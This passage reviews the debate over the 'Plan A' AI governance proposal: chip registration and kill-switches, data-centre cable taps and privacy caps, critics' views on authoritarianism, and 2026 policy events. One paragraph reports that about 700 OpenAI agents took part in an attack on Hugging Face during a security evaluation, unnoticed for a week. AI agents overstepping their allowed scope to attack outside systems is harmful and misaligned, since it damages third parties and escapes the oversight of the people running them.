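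His complaint about sovereignty is fair, although Canada and Mongolia could refuse. The plan is less coercive than the airstrikes in the draft treaty on the book's website, because the two strongest countries would accept the risk to their own property. But people living near the data centres would share that risk.

Plan A would end with governments giving AIs final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, an idea no one had discussed in 2025. This would happen around 2040, once people were very sure that the AIs were aligned, and elected leaders or party officials would keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander thinks the arrangement would protect people from dictators, since an AI in charge of the missiles could refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. But voters might be unable to remove the AIs, and it would be safe only if the scientists were right that the AIs were aligned.

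### Alexander's comparison with prescription drugs

Several people called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he reduces them to five requirements:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- So do the companies that buy the chips, which also need permission to resell them.
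- Data centres register, accept inspections and protect themselves against cyberattack.
- The chips eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States stop them.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts about their work, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

He compares this to American rules on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. He says the rules annoy doctors and patients, but Xanax still costs about $14 a month and nobody thinks the rules have created a dictatorship. AI chips should be easier to regulate, since a few large companies make them.

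He guesses that chip companies would go from being about as heavily regulated as the average American industry to the top 5 percent or so. This guess is rough, since a footnote gives his own estimate as a rise from the 40th percentile to the 75th, and that of a chip expert he consulted as a rise from the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison works well for factories and large data centres, but less well for the software that would let a foreign government stop the chips, because no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy. The drug rules also involve some surveillance of ordinary people, since the database holds patients' prescriptions. Alexander could answer that people have accepted this without losing their freedom. His own example of a bad ban, the one on cocaine, led to no-knock raids and drug cartels, which suggests that much depends on how many people want to break the rules.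 Few people would want smuggled chips for pleasure, as they want cocaine, but governments and companies might pay a great deal for them.

Alexander also points out that the Trump administration introduced several chip controls in January 2026, six months before Plan A. Chipmakers had to check their customers' identities, certify the physical security of their customers' customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. He says he had not heard any of Plan A's critics object to these rules, which is a good argument against selective outrage. But he also says the rules were part of a policy for selling certain chips to China, so they are a weaker precedent for controls on Americans who own chips at home.

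### The objection about home computers

Alexander's critics had asked whether they would need a licence for a laptop. He says no, because ordinary devices do not contain AI chips and are very inefficient substitutes for them. The largest successful training run spread over separate sites had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised chips. The authors estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble secretly.

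They foresee a problem if AI makes the economy grow so fast that factories produce far more consumer hardware. If total production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap it and sell permits, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both. At twice the current stock, a secret project would need only 2.5 to 5 percent of the world's devices. Without an AI boom, Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s. He says buyers would then pay a tax but would still not need a licence.

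Some readers were not reassured. One had built a home computer from old server parts in 2016, because powerful chips become cheap as they age. This reader feared losing the right to do so, and worried even more about the redesigned chips, which would restrict what their owners could do with them. Others asked how such a chip could exist, because graphics and AI both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. One predicted that companies would design chips just below any legal limit, people would train AI on those, and regulators would then have to lower the limit until it covered nearly everything.

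Recent history supports that prediction. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia made slightly weaker versions that complied. The government tightened the rules a year later, and limits aimed at data centres now also covered a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090. Americans could still buy the card.

Locks on consumer chips have a poor record too. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card, and miners later got around the limit on the others. The lock did not spy on users, which helps Alexander's case, but a government that needed a reliable lock might want it to monitor them.

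Other readers defended him. They said that AI chips differ measurably from gaming chips, and that a limit with a generous margin would not affect home users. One asked why anybody should care about a few hobbyists if the alternative might be extinction. The question is reasonable for people who accept the danger, but it implies that hobbyists would lose something. Alexander acknowledges this too, listing the tax on consumer hardware among the plan's costs.

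The objection is weak for 2026 but strong for the 2030s. Plan A would not take anyone's current computer, though MIRI's agreement would restrict owners of chip clusters much sooner. But nobody can promise that a government with the legal power to redesign home computers would use it only when production doubled.

### Reading what people ask an AI

Alexander's list of five requirements omits the provision that most alarmed the reviewer of *AI 2040*. Inspectors would tap data centres' optical cables to verify that the centres follow the rules, and governments could then read what passes through in plain text. Because *AI 2040* predicts that most of the economy will run on AI, the reviewer compares this to giving a government physical access to every file on your computer.

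Alexander mentions that Plan A calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning that the company keeps no record of what users ask, and he presents this as better than the current situation. In 2026, after a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen of its staff had earlier debated whether to alert the police to the shooter's use of ChatGPT. So companies already read some private conversations, and Alexander is right that critics of Plan A seldom mention this.

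The privacy guarantee is much thinner than he implies, though. The reviewer lists the plan's worldwide caps on computing power for running AI, by how private the use would be:

| Type of use | Cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention, for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| A probabilistic form of the guarantee | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No guarantee | 100 billion | 99.9% |

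The first row amounts to one H100 for every 80,000 people. Much of the third row would presumably run factories and laboratories rather than private conversations, and people might do most of their chatting on the middle tier. But people probably couldn't have both a strong model and complete privacy. After 2030, nobody could download a new model to run at home either, because Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

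One of the authors conceded in the comments that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use. If so, the authors could remove the most intrusive parts of the plan.

Séb Krier, who leads policy development on AGI at Google DeepMind, made the broader charge that Plan A "hands to the state the very structures needed for deep repression and control". He argued that past horrors came more often from states than from companies, and that the proposed system would catch governments that broke the deal but would not prevent them from abusing it.

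*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replied that the American government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that a president can commandeer a company or block its exports. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what one government can see now. The response also showed that Krier had misread a passage as expressing regret that the world had no central planner for AI, when it mentioned this as a constraint on what Plan A could propose.

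Their reply is convincing about how companies train AI, where more observers would make secret projects harder, but less convincing about private conversations. A person whose own government might read their messages gains nothing if a foreign government might read them too. It is also safer to make officials justify each use of a power to a court than to keep equipment always connected.

### Parts that a government could drop

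Alexander himself writes that a "less-idealistic government" could pass the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, and leave out the duty to publish research, which spreads it. The authors' reply to Krier does not settle this difficulty. The reviewer thinks governments would drop the privacy guarantee in the same way. The plan has elaborate mechanisms to keep both countries in the deal but none to make them respect their citizens' privacy.

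A commenter on the review generalised the point, arguing that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is an otherwise identical plan that gives more power to the governments carrying it out, and that those governments would always prefer the second plan. China, for example, has no obvious reason to insist on private conversations.

The author answered that governments could corrupt every other plan too, including doing nothing. This is true, and it makes Krier's objection less damaging to Plan A in particular. But the commenter's argument is still the best reason to prefer a scheme with few intrusive powers over one with many powers and many safeguards, because the safeguards on taps can be lost once governments have installed them.

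### Whether the critics believe in the danger

Mowshowitz noticed a "remarkably high correlation" between people who call controls on computing power authoritarian and people who doubt that anyone will build superintelligence soon. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the same observation about Plan A's opponents. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin says they call the plan a threat to freedom but do not seem to think superintelligence itself could concentrate power. Buterin doesn't know whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is coming in 2030. He would side with the opponents if he were confident of the first, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident of the second.

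Buterin describes many critics well, but not all. Ball expects very capable systems within a few years and still thinks regulation could lead to tyranny. Krier says the real question is whether someone worries most about AI taking over, companies, or "the abuse of power by empowered governments".

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok objected that people should not "cede lots of power to new institutions" without an extremely clear vision of the risks and the solutions. Ball had told Rob Wiblin something similar in 2025. Alexander answers that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be obvious. Until then, he wants people to have a plan ready and take reversible steps. This concedes part of Tabarrok's point, but governments that wait until the danger is obvious will be frightened, and fear tends to make governments careless about safeguards.

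Mowshowitz considered the writer Ramez Naam's version of the authoritarianism charge a good one because Naam listed Plan A's restrictions and acknowledged the good intentions behind it. Naam also called superintelligence "a made up threat". Mowshowitz replied that free countries had imposed harsher restrictions during the world wars, the Covid pandemic and the war on drugs without becoming dictatorships. He accepted that Plan A raises "obvious dangers from centralization" but denied that it was authoritarian at its core.

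Mowshowitz's wartime examples also support the other side. During the Second World War the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. The country remained a democracy, but the camps were a grave injustice. The restrictions he mentions were tolerable partly because they ended, whereas Neil Chilson had warned of a "permanent wartime footing".

Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but expected people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers. He hopes that trying Plan A would persuade leaders to switch to what its authors call Plan S, a nearly complete halt closer to his own proposals. The authors sympathise with Plan S but think such a deal would not last.

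They also imagine that AI research under Plan S would become as taboo as human cloning, and that progress would slow at least tenfold. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040*, who largely supports Plan A, doubts that a taboo would be enough and expects Plan S to need "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be much less clear than it is for cloning. So even for a reviewer who fears superintelligence, the charge of authoritarianism applies more to the full halt than to the slowdown.

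### The companies' warnings and Washington's response

By the time Plan A appeared, the American government was already holding back AI models without a treaty. Alexander reports that it temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, out of concern about hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return only after the company promised more safeguards. Anthropic had voluntarily kept another model, Mythos, from the public. Alexander describes the resulting system as an informal one in which companies "voluntarily" delay a release until they can satisfy the government.

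This weakens the claim that any control over AI leads to dictatorship, since a country can evidently block a model and remain free. It also supports Ball's fear of discretionary power, because officials in the informal system can decide case by case, and a company that needs their goodwill may not dare to sue. Under Max Tegmark's product law, a company would know what it had to prove and to whom.

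The summer's accidents made it harder to call the danger imaginary. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (August 2026) shows that the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. Ball had trusted laboratories to notice a dangerous model, withhold it and alert the authorities. The attack was far less serious than an extinction, but it is evidence against relying on the laboratories to notice danger in time.

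In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026), he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. Ball worked for Altman by then, but Altman's position is not evidence that Ball had changed his mind.

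Amodei's appeal made slowing AI look less extreme, but it did not answer the charge of authoritarianism, because he was not proposing a worldwide prohibition. His second step even fits Chilson's warning about "incumbent firms", because an agreement between the leading companies on how fast to develop AI could protect them from newcomers.

President Trump showed no interest in the kind of authority that critics feared. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that he had promised not to hold the industry back. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) describes as voluntary and legally unenforceable. On 25 September the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents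 and a continuing dialogue (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue*, Axios, September 2026).

That channel somewhat resembles an early stage of the MIRI team's plan, in which the two governments warn each other about large training runs. Plan A's inspections would require both governments to go much further. Plan A puts the chance that governments would adopt something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate by the time he appeared on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.
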